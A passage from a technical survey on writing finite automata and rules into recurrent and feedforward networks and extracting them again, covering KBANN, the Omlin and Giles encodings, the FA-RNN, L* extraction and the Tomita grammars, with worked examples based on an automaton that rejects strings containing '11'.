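The feedback makes the chain of rules as long as the string, so ω = 4 is no longer safe. At that value, the q3 unit's activation would eventually rise above 0.5 even on a string of 0s, unless something rounds the state between steps.

Richard Maclin and Shavlik used this approach to improve the Chou–Fasman algorithm, which predicts from a protein's sequence of amino acids where the chain folds into helices and sheets. The algorithm starts a helix where several neighbouring amino acids tend to form helices, and extends it until it reaches others that break it. Whether the next amino acid belongs to a helix therefore depends partly on whether a helix is already under way, so rules about single positions can't express the algorithm without a state.

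Inserting rules reduced errors on this problem too, as it did on Shavlik's other three, but that comparison does not show how much the state contributed and how much the rules did.

### Several states at once

In a *nondeterministic* automaton, one symbol may lead from a state to several next states or to none. The automaton accepts a string if at least one of the possible paths ends in an accepting state. Such automata are often easier to write. For example, this one accepts the binary strings that do contain "11", the opposite of the no-11 language:

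| State | On 0 | On 1 |
|---|---|---|
| r1 (start) | r1 | r1 or r2 |
| r2 | none | r3 |
| r3 (accepting) | r3 | r3 |

At each 1, the automaton can follow a path to r2 that treats this 1 as the start of a "11". If the next symbol is a 0, that path ends.

A network does not have to guess. It keeps one on/off unit per state and turns on every state that some path could have reached. Each symbol has a 0/1 transition matrix N, as in a linear network, but a column may now hold several 1s or none. The update is

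s(t) = step( N s(t−1) )

where step turns every positive number into 1. On 0110 the active states are {r1}, {r1, r2}, {r1, r2, r3} and {r1, r3}, and the network accepts because r3 is on at the end. Each unit computes an OR over the states that lead to it. Without the threshold, the entry for r3 would count the paths, one for each place where "11" occurs, so after a thousand 1s it would stand at 999.

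The alternative is to convert the automaton into a deterministic one first, with a state for each set of original states that can be active together. An automaton with n states can have up to 2ⁿ such sets. To recognise strings whose 20th symbol from the end is a 1, a nondeterministic automaton needs 21 states. A deterministic one has to store the last 20 symbols, which takes 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 states. With Minsky's layout, that would mean about two million units instead of 21.

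Smooth units can also run nondeterministic automata. The sparse second-order encoding of Carrasco and colleagues has only positive transition weights, so an extra active state can only strengthen the units that should be on, and their two inequalities guarantee stability here too. The Omlin and Giles encoding is harder to adapt because its −H weights let a state that the automaton is leaving turn off a unit that another path has just turned on.

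### Unrolled networks for three kinds of automata

Recent constructions present these updates as feedforward networks. Dhayalkar (2025), in *Neural Networks as Universal Finite-State Machines*, uses the thresholded matrix update for nondeterministic automata but gives each symbol of the string its own layer. A string of 30 symbols passes through at least 30 layers, which share a small set of matrices. The network computes the same function as a recurrent network, with the recurrent steps unrolled into layers.

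The construction also covers *empty moves*, which change the state without reading a symbol. After each symbol, the network applies the matrix of empty moves up to n times, until no new state turns on. Two of the published formulas need correcting. The transition matrix must be transposed for the update, and the matrix of empty moves needs 1s on its diagonal, since otherwise a state turns off as soon as the network follows an empty move out of it.

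Dhayalkar set network weights directly from random automata. The networks and automata made the same accept-or-reject decision on 99.4% of test strings for automata with 6 states and on 95.4% for those with 20. A correct implementation of an exact construction would agree on every string. In separate tests without empty moves, the active states matched perfectly, which suggests that the errors come from the empty moves or the final decision.

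A *probabilistic* automaton of the kind that reads strings moves to each possible next state with a certain probability. Dhayalkar (2025), in *Symbolic Feedforward Networks for Probabilistic Finite Automata*, drops the threshold and multiplies a vector of state probabilities by one matrix per symbol. Suppose the no-11 automaton misses each 1 with probability 0.1 and then stays where it is, except in q3, where it stays anyway. On the string 11 the probabilities of q1, q2 and q3 develop like this:

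(1, 0, 0) → (0.1, 0.9, 0) → (0.01, 0.18, 0.81)

The automaton therefore accepts with probability 0.01 + 0.18 = 0.19. Every step is linear, so the automaton is also a linear recurrent network. The paper's formula for empty moves is wrong because it adds up successive powers of a matrix, which counts some probability more than once and makes the total exceed 1.

To get a yes-or-no answer, one can accept the strings whose probability exceeds a cut-off. With exact arithmetic, these strings may form a language that is not regular, so no DFA could replace the automaton. A network that stores each probability in a fixed number of bits has finitely many hidden states, so the language it accepts is always regular.

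*Alternating* automata extend nondeterministic automata by combining next states with AND as well as OR. An existential state accepts the rest of the string if at least one of its next states does, and a universal state accepts only if all of them do. *Logic-Gated Time-Shared Feedforward Networks for Alternating Finite Automata* (Dhayalkar, 2026) uses KBANN's biases to implement the two types, with 0.5 for existential (OR) states and the in-degree minus 0.5 for universal (AND) states.

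This construction does not match the definition, because it applies the AND to the states that lead into a universal state instead of the states that follow it. For example, if a universal start state leads on the symbol a to one accepting state and one non-accepting state, the automaton by definition rejects the string "a", because both next states would have to accept. The network, however, turns both states on and accepts the string because one of them is accepting.

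A small repair cannot fix this construction, because the network has too few hidden states. Dhayalkar notes that alternating automata can be doubly exponentially smaller than DFAs, so some with n states need far more than 2ⁿ deterministic states. A network of n on/off units has at most 2ⁿ hidden states, so it cannot replace such an automaton while reading from left to right. Dhayalkar reports perfect agreement on random alternating automata, which is hard to reconcile with the counterexample unless the reference program used the network's own rule.

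Reading the string from its last symbol to its first solves the problem. Each unit then records whether its state would accept the part of the string already read. Initially, the units for the accepting states are on. For each symbol, every unit computes an OR or an AND over the units for its *next* states. The network accepts the string if the start state's unit is on at the end. This takes n units, but the network must have the whole string before it can begin.

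### Text patterns

A *regular expression* is a compact notation for a regular language. The pattern `(0|10)*1?` describes the binary strings without "11". Each such string is any number of blocks, each either 0 or 10, followed by an optional 1. Programmers also use regular expressions to search text and sort messages. Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Cold-Start and Interpretability*, turn a set of these patterns into a recurrent network, the FA-RNN, which they can use immediately and train later. One of their patterns recognises questions about distance by matching any sentence that contains "how far", "how long" or "distance".

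The conversion has three steps:

1. **Pattern to automaton.** Standard algorithms turn the pattern into an automaton with as few states as possible. To keep it small, Jiang and colleagues treat the wildcard, which stands for any word, as a single special word. A word like "distance" can then follow both its own transition and the wildcard's, so more than one state may be active.
2. **Automaton to tensor.** The words' 0/1 transition matrices, stacked together, form a *tensor*, a three-dimensional table with V × K × K entries for V words and K states. The network is linear, with no threshold, so its final score is the number of accepting paths.
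3. **Factorisation.** A vocabulary of 10,000 words and 100 states would give 100 million entries. Jiang and colleagues approximate the tensor by a sum of r simple terms, each made of one vector over words, one over old states and one over new states. With r = 100, that leaves about a million numbers. For a 100-state automaton, this rank kept the error of the approximation to 1% or less.

The no-11 automaton shows what such terms can look like. Its tensor has 18 entries, and three terms reproduce it exactly:

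| Symbols | Old states | Change to the new state vector |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | q1, q2, q3 | add 1 to q3 |
| 0 | q1, q2 | add 1 to q1, subtract 1 from q3 |
| 1 | q1 | add 1 to q2, subtract 1 from q3 |

The automaton goes to q3 by default, but a 0 in q1 or q2 takes it to q1, and a 1 in q1 takes it to q2. The three terms use 24 numbers, more than the original 18, because this form saves numbers only when the vocabulary is large.

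Factorisation also gives every word a vector of r numbers. Jiang and colleagues blend these vectors with *word embeddings*, which are learned from large amounts of text and give related words similar vectors. Training can then extend a pattern to words its writer did not think of. The researchers can also add states with no transitions, as spare room for training, and insert new patterns into a trained network by placing the new matrices beside the old ones. A last layer combines the matches into a label, using arithmetic versions of AND, OR and NOT.

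Jiang and colleagues tested the FA-RNN on airline queries, general questions and spam messages. Without any training data, it labelled 86.5%, 62.0% and 93.0% of the test sentences correctly, compared with 87.0%, 64.4% and 93.2% for the patterns themselves. The small losses come from the factorisation and the word embeddings. The next table gives the percentage of correct labels for the FA-RNN, a BiGRU (a common recurrent network that reads the sentence in both directions) and a BiGRU that also receives the pattern matches as inputs.

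| Task | Training data used | FA-RNN | BiGRU | BiGRU with pattern matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline queries, 26 labels | 1% | 90.43 | 70.69 | 82.84 |
| | 10% | 90.79 | 88.35 | 90.01 |
| | 100% | 96.52 | 96.75 | 96.56 |
| General questions, 6 labels | 1% | 67.75 | 62.70 | 66.30 |
| | 10% | 79.60 | 80.05 | 80.25 |
| | 100% | 91.30 | 91.50 | 92.00 |
| Spam, 2 labels | 1% | 93.10 | 89.60 | 90.95 |
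| | 10% | 96.75 | 95.95 | 96.75 |
| | 100% | 98.80 | 98.40 | 98.55 |

The patterns help most with 1% of the data, which for the airline queries means about 40 sentences for 26 labels. Most of the advantage is gone at 10%, much as Shavlik found with KBANN. But when Jiang and colleagues started the FA-RNN from random weights and trained it on all the data, it reached only 80.6% on the general questions, compared with 91.3% with the patterns. This simpler, almost linear network still needed the patterns when it had plenty of data, while the BiGRU did not.

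Unlabeled sentences, if available, also allow an easier use of the patterns. Jiang and colleagues used the patterns to label the training sentences, then trained an ordinary BiGRU on them. It did about as well as the FA-RNN on all three tasks, but first had to be trained on thousands of sentences.

In *Neuralizing Regular Expressions for Slot Filling*, Jiang, Jin and Tu (2021) extended the method from labelling whole sentences to labelling individual words, such as the destination in a flight request. They converted the patterns into *transducers*, automata that also produce output, and then into a recurrent network that reads in both directions. This network too did best when there were few or no training examples, and it remained competitive when there were many.

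### Rules with variables

KBANN accepts only *propositional* rules, whose conditions are fixed statements that are either true or false. It cannot directly translate "x is a grandparent of z if x is a parent of y and y is a parent of z", because this rule applies to any three people and each unit stands for one particular statement, such as "Ann is a parent of Bob".

If the list of people is fixed, a designer can write out every case. For 100 people, this takes 10,000 units for "parent", another 10,000 for "grandparent", and a million copies of the rule. Towell and Shavlik did this on a small scale for the gene boundaries, using a loop over 60 positions to generate 120 rules that count a C or a T at a given position as a Y. The method fails when a new person appears, because the network has no units for that person. Unless the copies share their weights, training that corrects the rule for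 Ann and Bob doesn't change the other copies.

Text patterns that compare two parts of the text pose the same difficulty. The pattern "any word followed by the same word" contains a variable, and an automaton can match it only by storing the last word in its state. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, that takes at least 10,000 states. If the repeated part can be a phrase of any length, no finite automaton can recognize the pattern.

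Some rules set no limit on the number of objects or the depth of the structures they build. Their cases can't all be written out, and a network usually has a fixed size. In 1994 Shavlik wrote that methods for inserting such theories into networks were lacking. He pointed to networks that store a stack or a nested structure in a fixed number of units. These networks record each item less precisely as more are added, so finite precision limits how much they can store. Later systems, such as Neural Logic Machines and Logic Tensor Networks, combine logical reasoning with gradient training, but Dhayalkar observes that they often need specialised architectures or additional training objectives.

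## Training a network after rules have been written in

Handwritten rules are often incomplete or partly wrong, as the promoter rules were. Training on examples can fill gaps and correct mistakes, but it can also damage rules that were right. Lee Giles and Christian Omlin studied this for automata in the early 1990s, using the second-order networks from their encoding.

### From partial rules to a revised automaton

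Giles and Omlin (1993), in *Extraction, Insertion and Refinement of Symbolic Rules in Dynamically Driven Recurrent Neural Networks*, discuss how to insert rules, train the network and then check and correct the rules. For a partly known automaton, the procedure is:

1. Set up a network with one unit per known state, a response unit, and spare units if the rules may have left out some states.
2. For each known transition, set the usual weights (at most three) to +H or −H, and give the units involved a bias of −H/2.
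3. Give all other weights small random values between −W and W.
4. Train the network on strings with the labels "accept" and "reject".
5. Extract an automaton from the trained network and compare its transitions with the inserted ones.

Inserting rules sets few of the network's weights. A fully connected network for a 100-state automaton over two symbols has 101 × 101 × 2 = 20,402 second-order weights, and encoding the complete automaton sets at most 600 of them. Omlin and Giles consider this an advantage when the rules may be wrong, because the rest of the network can still adapt.

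A missing transition leaves the network with no active state. If the designer of the no-11 network doesn't know that a 0 leads from q2 back to q1, then after the string 10 no unit receives much more than its bias, and at H = 8 all outputs are close to 0.018. The network rejects 10 and every string that begins with it, so training has to supply the missing weights.

### What the early experiments found

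Giles and Omlin (1992), in *Inserting rules into recurrent neural networks*, inserted different amounts of partial knowledge about simple grammars and then trained the networks on example strings. Training time improved "by orders of magnitude", even with only a small fraction of the transitions inserted, and generalisation did not appear to suffer. Omlin and Giles (1992), in *Training Second-Order Recurrent Neural Networks Using Hints*, claimed more cautiously that even weak hints seemed to shorten training by one order of magnitude.

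In their later paper on constructing automata, Omlin and Giles describe the improvement as "proportional" (their quotation marks) to the amount of inserted knowledge. That is hard to reconcile with a huge gain from a small fraction of the transitions. The early gain may be large because the first few rules determine which unit represents which state. A network with random weights has to learn this assignment, and there are more than three million ways to assign ten units to ten states.

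The gain was in speed, not in accuracy as with Shavlik's networks.

The main evidence that training can correct wrong rules comes from Omlin and Giles's *Rule revision with recurrent neural networks* (1996). They inserted rules into a network, some of them wrong, and then trained it on strings from a known, randomly generated grammar. The automata they extracted afterwards showed that training had preserved the correct rules and corrected the wrong ones. The result is encouraging, but it covers a single grammar, and the researchers already knew the correct rules. On a real problem, where the correct rules are unknown, comparing the inserted rules with the extracted ones shows which rules training changed, but not whether the changes are improvements.

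The two papers on revision also define a wrong rule differently. In the 1996 paper it is a rule outside the grammar that generated the strings, while in the 1993 paper it is a rule that contradicts the training data. A rule that no training string uses can be wrong only by the 1996 definition, and the training data then contains no evidence against it.

A later experiment inserted much vaguer knowledge and gained much less. In *Knowledge Extraction and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Schellhammer, Diederich and colleagues (1998) trained first-order Elman networks on 106 short sentences from a primary-school reader. They replaced each word with one of ten categories, such as noun or verb, and trained the networks to predict the next category. Word-pair statistics suggested that nouns and sentence boundaries were the most useful categories for prediction, so they set some of the links from these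 two inputs to +4 in a network with 11 hidden units and otherwise random initial weights between −0.1 and 0.1.

The error fell faster early in training, especially with five or eight such links per input, but the network learned only slightly faster overall. With 11 links per input, every hidden unit responded strongly to both categories, which probably made the units too similar. Schellhammer and colleagues add that long enough training erases any trace of the initial bias. Their experiment is a poor test of automaton insertion, though, because the strong links only marked two inputs as important and did not encode any transitions.

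### How strong to make the rules

Training favours a smaller H than stability does, and the reason lies in how the error reaches each weight. If E is the error, backpropagation computes

∂E/∂Wᵢⱼₖ = Σₜ δᵢ(t) hⱼ(t−1) xₖ(t)

where δᵢ(t) is the error signal arriving at unit i at step t, multiplied by the slope of the sigmoid there. Because the product hⱼxₖ picks out a single transition, each string mainly affects the transitions it uses, and evidence about one rule leaves most of the others alone.

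The trouble comes from the sigmoid's slope, which is h(1 − h) for a unit with output h. The slope is 0.25 at the midpoint but only 0.018 at an output of 0.982, the value for an on unit at H = 8.

For example, the no-11 network should accept the string 10, which requires a verdict weight of +H from q2 to the response unit for the symbol 0. The designer may have left this weight at 0 or wrongly set it to −H. The table shows roughly how many updates gradient descent needs before the network accepts 10. It assumes that only this weight changes, the q2 unit is fully on, the learning rate is 1 and the error is half the squared difference between output and target.

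| H | Output of an on unit | Slope there | Updates if the weight starts at 0 | Updates if it starts at −H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.731 | 0.197 | 7 | 32 |
| 4 | 0.881 | 0.105 | 16 | 430 |
| 6 | 0.953 | 0.045 | 32 | 8,100 |
| 8 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 70 | 163,000 |
| 12 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 430 | 66 million |

Training can fill a gap in the rules at every H in the table. Reversing a wrong rule becomes practically impossible around H = 8, because the wrong weight and the bias together push the response unit's output to 0.000006, where the sigmoid is almost flat.

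The cross-entropy error, now the usual choice for classification, removes part of the problem. Its gradient at the output unit doesn't include that unit's slope, so at H = 8 training with it would reverse the wrong classification in about 13 updates. It doesn't help in the same way with transitions between states, because their error signals are still multiplied by the slopes of the state units.

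The −H weights in the Omlin and Giles encoding make some of these transitions especially hard to correct. If the automaton should stay in q1 on a 1, but the designer has written a transition to q2, then a weight of −8 from the q1 unit to itself turns the unit off. Its output and slope both fall to 0.000006. In the sparse encoding of Carrasco and colleagues, which has no −H weights, the slope would be 0.018.

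Long strings are also harder to train on, because the error signal shrinks as it is passed back through them. Omlin and Giles prove that a fixed point is stable only if the derivative of the update there is below 1, so that small disturbances shrink from step to step. Backpropagation multiplies the error signal by the same derivative at each step. Take a unit that keeps itself on with a weight of H and a bias of −H/2. At H = 8 the derivative is 0.17, so after ten symbols less than 0.000002% of the error signal is left. At H = 5 it is 0.62, and 0.8% is left. A unit that reliably holds its state therefore passes back little information about what put it in that state. Starting with short strings reduces the problem.

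Rules that are too weak fail for the opposite reason. At H = 3 the no-11 network already gets 101 wrong, so training begins with a network that can't keep its states apart. Random weights can also drown out a weak rule, and the first few updates may overwrite it, so the rule is at best a hint about which way the weights should move.

Rules don't all need the same strength. In a network with H = 8, a doubtful transition could have a weight of 5. The next state's unit would then reach only about 0.71, where the slope is 0.21 instead of 0.018, and stronger transitions afterwards would push the signal back up. A weak weight doesn't work for a transition from a state to itself, because the signal would pass through it at every step and fade.

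### Losing a rule without losing accuracy

Frasconi, Gori and colleagues (1996) warn in *Representation of Finite State Automata in Recurrent Radial Basis Function Networks* that refinement may often destroy the inserted knowledge. The no-11 network shows how this can happen even while all the network's answers remain correct.

Three weights of +8 lead into the q3 unit, one from q2 and two from q3 itself. If all three drop to 0, the unit stays at 0.018. After "11" the q1 and q2 units are off too, and with all units off the network outputs "reject". At H = 8 the residual activations are too small to turn any unit back on. The all-off vector now represents q3, so the network still classifies every string correctly.

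Training could easily produce this change. Weight decay, a common option that steadily shrinks all weights, would remove any that aren't needed to keep the error low. Anyone who then read the q3 unit to find out whether "11" had occurred would get the wrong answer every time. An extraction method that groups similar hidden states could still find three groups and return the original automaton. Training would then have preserved the rule by the standard that Giles and Omlin used, which compares automata, but destroyed it for someone who relies on the labels of the units.

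Other losses do change whether the network accepts a string, but only for strings that a test may not contain. Suppose training changes only one weight in the original network at H = 8, lowering the connection from q1 to itself on a 0 from 8 to 6.5. During a run of 0s, the q1 unit's value now falls slowly, from 0.92 after one symbol to 0.80 after ten and 0.57 after nineteen. The network accepts runs of up to 20 zeros and rejects all longer ones. Only about one in 4,000 random strings of 1,000 symbols contains a run of 21 zeros. Practically all random strings of that length also contain "11", so their correct label is "reject" whatever happens to q1.

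Recomputing the stability conditions from the weights after training takes little computation and would catch the weakened self-connection. Inspecting the q3 unit's incoming weights would reveal the first loss. The stability conditions assume one unit per state, so they can't be used to check networks in which training has spread each state over many units.

### Keeping the weights inside a safe region

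A designer can also prevent these losses by restricting the weights during training. The 1995 method of Frasconi and colleagues produces both a network and a *feasible region*, a set of weight values for which the network provably retains the inserted rules. Training can then fit the weights to the data within that region.

The range method of Carrasco and colleagues gives such a region for the no-11 automaton. Take their sparse encoding, with three state units and an output unit that sends no signals back. It has 24 possible weights, nine of which encode the rules. Call a unit on if its output is at least 0.95 and off if it is at most 0.05. The following limits are enough:

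- The nine rule weights stay between 9 and 15.
- The other 15 weights stay between −0.5 and 0.5.
- The biases stay between −5.5 and −5.

A unit that should turn on receives at least 9 × 0.95 from the current state. In the worst case it loses 5.5 through its bias and 2 × 0.5 × 0.05 through stray weights, which leaves a net input of 3.0 and an output of 0.953. A unit that should stay off receives at most −5 + 0.5 + 2 × 15 × 0.05 = −3.0, which gives an output of 0.047. Both outputs are within their ranges, so every step is correct and the network matches the automaton on all strings. After each update, the training program only has to move any weight outside its interval back to the nearest limit.

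The drawback is that training within this region can no longer change which strings the network accepts. It accepts exactly the strings without "11", however many examples contradict the rule. Training can only change how close the outputs are to 0 and 1.

A less rigid choice is to protect some rules and free others. If the designer trusts every rule except the one for a 1 in q2, the four weights for that case can range from −15 to 15, as long as the remaining rule weights stay above 10. The same calculation still guarantees the right verdict on every string without "11", and the network learns from the examples what to do after a "11". The designer must know in advance which rule is doubtful.

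In the speech-recognition networks of Frasconi and colleagues, training could still adjust how many time steps each transition took. But looking back in 1996, they said the model's main limitation was that the designer had to specify every transition except the self-loops, and that training couldn't develop a suitable automaton from examples.

They had tried to soften this by adding a second, freely trained module to the one that held the rules. The 1996 paper instead protects the network's behaviour as an automaton while letting its transitions change. It places a layer of Gaussian units, whose output is close to 1 only near a chosen point, between the input and the state units. Each Gaussian unit detects one pair of state and symbol, and each state unit computes an OR over the pairs that lead to it. The no-11 automaton would need six Gaussian units and three state units. Since the pairs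 are known beforehand, training can be limited to the weights from the Gaussian units to the state units, and an extra penalty discourages state outputs between 0 and 1.

Frasconi and colleagues report that networks successfully learned regular languages this way without any inserted transitions. The hidden states formed very small clusters, which makes it easier to extract an automaton. However, the penalty favours any network that behaves like an automaton, even a wrong one, so it does not protect any particular rule.

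### Whether the speed-up carries over to current models

The speed-ups reported in 1992 were for sigmoid networks learning simple grammars. Terzić, Siems and their colleagues recently used state-tracking experiments to test what linear recurrent networks learn from examples, so their results don't establish whether inserting transitions would make such networks learn faster. The regular-expression networks of Jiang and colleagues are closer to the early work, but the reported gain from starting with patterns was in accuracy, not training time.

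The balance between rule strength and ease of training is probably different in a linear network. Its units don't saturate, so a designer can insert a transition at full strength without blocking the gradient. With the exact 0/1 matrices of an automaton, the error signal passes back through any number of symbols without shrinking, and a wrong entry is as easy to change as a missing one.

The inserted rules are also easier to damage, because nothing pulls the hidden state back towards a one-hot code. Suppose the entry that leads from q1 to q3 on input 1 starts at 0, and training raises it to 0.01. On a string that repeats 10, each repetition adds 0.01 to q3, and nothing reduces q3. After 100 repetitions q3 reaches 1, the same value as q1, although the string contains no "11". In the sigmoid network at H = 12, a stray weight of the same relative size would be 0.12, well below the 0.93 that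 this network tolerates on strings of any length.

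## Reading a network back as an automaton

Extracting an automaton from a network requires deciding which hidden vectors count as the same state. Other choices follow from that one: which strings to run through the network, what to do when two vectors counted as the same state lead to different states, and when to stop.

### Cells and clusters

Lee Giles and colleagues grouped hidden states into automaton states in the early 1990s, and he and Omlin published the best-known version in 1996. Weiss and colleagues summarise it as a search through a grid:

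1. Divide the range of every unit into q equal intervals, which cuts the hidden space into cells.
2. Start with the cell that contains the initial hidden state.
3. For each new cell, take the vector that first reached it, feed in every symbol, and record which cells the results fall into.
4. Mark the cell as accepting if the network accepts at that first vector.
5. When no new cells turn up, minimise the automaton by merging states that no continuation can tell apart.

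The no-11 network in the Omlin and Giles encoding, with H = 8, makes this easy. Take two intervals per unit, so that an output counts as low below 0.5 and high above it. The grid can ignore the response unit, which sends no signal back. Three of the eight cells turn up:

| First string to reach the cell | Outputs of q1, q2, q3 | Cell | Next cell on 0 | Next cell on 1 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
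| empty string | 1, 0, 0 | high, low, low | high, low, low | low, high, low | accept |
| 1 | 0.000006, 0.982, 0.018 | low, high, low | high, low, low | low, low, high | accept |
| 11 | 0.018, 0.000007, 0.982 | low, low, high | low, low, high | low, low, high | reject |

This is the original transition table.

With one interval per unit, the whole space is a single cell. Both symbols lead from the start vector back into it, so the search produces an automaton with one accepting state, which accepts every string. Splitting only the range of the q3 unit gives the same result, even though that unit perfectly separates accepted strings from rejected ones. The vector for q2 falls into the same cell as the start vector, and the search follows each cell only once, so it never tries a second 1. Minimisation can't fix this because it only merges states.

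A grid with 50 intervals per unit is too fine. A unit that is on outputs 0.982 after some strings and 0.979 after others, and these values fall on either side of the interval boundary at 0.98. The search finds seven cells, of which two behave like q1, two like q2 and three like q3. Minimisation merges them into three states, so the extra cells are harmless here, but only because the search could finish.

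In larger networks the search often can't be completed. Weiss and colleagues divided each unit's range into two intervals, which gave even their smallest trained network 2⁵⁰ cells. After 1,000 seconds the searches were still incomplete, often with more than 60,000 states, and the automata lacked a path for almost every string of 1,000 symbols. They were often more than 99% accurate on strings that did have a path, but the researchers point out that this may mean little, because with so many cells nearly every vector can have its own.

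Clustering avoids empty cells by grouping only vectors that occur. The usual algorithm, k-means, sorts the vectors into k groups around k centres. *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, by William Merrill and Nikolaos Tsilivis, describes a typical method, which records the hidden state after every prefix of every training string and clusters the vectors. A majority vote within each cluster then determines whether it accepts or rejects and which cluster follows on each input symbol. If a cluster contains both q1 and q2 vectors, some of them lead to q3 on a 1 and others don't, but the vote keeps only the majority's transition and so hides the evidence that the cluster is too coarse.

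Both methods fix the grouping before they use the transitions, so people usually run them with several values of q or k and keep the automaton that looks best.

### Asking the network questions

Dana Angluin's L\* algorithm, published in 1987, learns an automaton from a teacher that answers two kinds of question. In a *membership query*, the learner asks whether a given string belongs to the language. In an *equivalence query*, the learner proposes a complete automaton, and the teacher either agrees or returns a *counterexample*, a string that the automaton misclassifies. Weiss and colleagues use the trained network as the teacher.

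L\* keeps a table of verdicts. Each row stands for a string that leads to some state, and each column for a continuation that may tell states apart. With the no-11 network as teacher, the only column at first is the empty continuation. The network accepts the empty string, 0 and 1, so all the rows look alike, and L\* proposes one state that accepts everything. The teacher returns the counterexample 11. L\* adds the continuation 1 as a column and extends the table until every row followed by one more symbol matches a row it already has:

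| String | Verdict on the string | Verdict when a 1 follows | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty | accept | accept | q1 |
| 1 | accept | reject | q2 |
| 11 | reject | reject | q3 |

The string 10 has the same row as the empty string, so a 0 leads from q2 back to q1. The strings 110 and 111 have the same row as 11, so both 0 and 1 lead from q3 back to q3. L\* proposes the correct automaton after membership queries on only 11 different strings, without using any hidden states.

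The network answers membership queries by running on the string. Equivalence queries are harder because the network has far too many hidden states to compare with the proposed automaton state by state, as a standard algorithm can do for two automata. Testing strings can't prove that the two are equivalent.

Weiss and colleagues approximate the answer by comparing the proposed automaton with a second, rougher one, built from the hidden states as in the grid method but starting with a single cell. They run both automata on the same strings and look for two kinds of conflict. If the network and the proposed automaton classify a string differently, that string is a counterexample. If one cell matches two different states of the proposed automaton, either that automaton or the cell is wrong, and they use the network to determine which.

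In the example, the start vector matches the single cell to q1. After the network reads a 1, it is still in that cell, but the proposed automaton is in q2. The continuation 1 distinguishes q1 from q2, so the search runs the network on the strings 1 and 11. The network accepts 1 and rejects 11, as the proposed automaton predicts, so the search keeps the proposal and splits the cell to separate the start vector from the vector reached after 1. A classifier trained on these two vectors draws the boundary, which adds exactly one cell. If the network had accepted both strings, the search would have returned 11 to L\* as a counterexample.

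Every counterexample found this way is a real disagreement with the network, and the final automaton separates states only where the network treats some strings differently. A coarse grid can therefore no longer add false states, but the search can still miss real ones, because it may stop when the two machines agree with each other but both differ from the network. To make this less likely, Weiss and colleagues supply one accepted and one rejected string at the start and make the first split along as many as ten units at once. In one of their experiments, the search still stopped at a two-state automaton that matched its network poorly.

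The directed search finds much more than random testing does. Weiss and colleagues trained two networks to recognise balanced brackets among ordinary letters. No finite automaton can do this at every depth of nesting, but with each counterexample L\* built an automaton that handled one more level. Within 400 seconds the automata reached depth 8 and agreed with the networks on 99.98% of the training strings. With counterexamples from random testing, the automata stopped at depths 2 and 3, with 87% and 94% agreement. The search also found an unbalanced string that one of the networks accepted, even though that network had classified all of its some 44,600 training strings correctly.

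The method works poorly when a network has learned something messy. After three minutes on the email-address network that accepted "25.net", L\* had built a 134-state automaton whose accuracy on the training strings was close to chance. L\* cannot tolerate noise, so it treats each quirk of the network as part of the language.

Okudono, Waga and colleagues (2020), in *Weighted Automata Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks via Regression on State Spaces*, extended the approach to networks that output a number instead of accepting or rejecting a string. The table then holds numbers, and a row needs no state of its own if it is a weighted sum of other rows, so the result is a weighted automaton. To find counterexamples, they fitted a function from the network's hidden states to the automaton's states and used it to choose which strings to try next. On networks trained to imitate random weighted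 automata, the extracted automata were accurate and ran about 1,300 times faster than the networks. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2019), in *Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples*, instead learned deterministic automata that give each next symbol a probability. These probabilities always form a proper distribution, which weighted automata in general don't guarantee.

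### Merging the states of a prefix tree

Merrill and Tsilivis avoid equivalence queries by working from a fixed sample of strings. They first build a *prefix tree*, an automaton with one state for each distinct prefix of the sample strings. Each state stores the network's output (accept or reject) and hidden vector for that prefix. The tree reproduces the sample perfectly and accepts nothing else. The method then merges two states if their outputs match and their hidden vectors point in nearly the same direction, with a cosine above 1 − κ. Merging creates loops, which let the automaton handle new strings.

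For the no-11 network, the two strings 0110 and 1010 are enough. Their tree has nine states:

| Prefixes | Verdict | Hidden vector close to | Merged state |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty, 0, 10, 1010 | accept | (1, 0, 0) | q1 |
| 1, 01, 101 | accept | (0, 1, 0) | q2 |
| 011, 0110 | reject | (0, 0, 1) | q3 |

The sample has no example of reading a 1 in q3, so that transition is missing. The method rejects any string without a path through the automaton, which happens to be correct in this case.

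The threshold κ has the same role as the grid size. On a language that repeats "ab", Merrill and Tsilivis found that κ = 0.5 merged so many states that the automaton accepted only the empty string. With κ = 0.01 the automaton was correct but had many redundant states, which minimisation removed. They therefore recommend a small κ followed by minimisation, and they prove a condition under which a given κ never merges two different states. For a network of 100 units and κ = 0.01, it is enough that every hidden vector, scaled to length 1, lies within about 0.029 of its fully saturated version.

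Merrill and Tsilivis extracted automata from the same network after 2 and after 20 passes through the training data. Its test accuracy was already 100% after two passes, but the later network yielded the right automaton from far fewer strings. The number of states before minimisation also tended to fall as training went on. They suggest that the weights keep growing after the network has learned the task, which increases saturation and tightens the clusters, much as a larger H does in a written network.

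### Results on the Tomita grammars

Most comparisons of extraction methods use seven small languages with two-letter alphabets, which Masaru Tomita published in 1982. The fourth resembles the no-11 language, since it forbids three of the same letter in a row. Merrill and Tsilivis trained simple recurrent networks with 100 units on each language and built the prefix trees from 300 strings of ten letters. The table shows how often the extracted automata agreed with the networks on new strings of up to 50 letters. The state counts exclude the rejecting dead state.

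| Tomita language | States needed | State merging | k-means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: only a's | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2: "ab" repeated | 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 3: after an odd run of a's, an even run of b's | 4 | 100% | 100% |
| 4: no "aaa" | 3 | 100% | 100% |
| 5: even numbers of a's and of b's | 4 | 100% | 100% |
| 6: numbers of a's and b's differ by a multiple of 3 | 3 | 100% | 100% |
| 7: b's, then a's, then b's, then a's | 4 | 99.62% | 57.35% |

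On the seventh language, state merging recovered the exact automaton in three of five runs, while k-means ended with a single state. Weiss and colleagues had already used queries to extract all seven automata from networks of a different type, taking under two seconds for each automaton.

These languages are too easy to show which method is better, and larger automata are a better test. Weiss and colleagues also trained networks on random languages. Their main experiment used ten-state automata over three letters. Nearly all the extracted automata had 10 or 11 states, though one had 155, and they agreed with their networks on at least 99.8% of test strings, even when the strings were 1,000 letters long. Across a wider set of 54 random languages, the procedure recovered the target language exactly for 36.

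### Other alphabets, outputs and architectures

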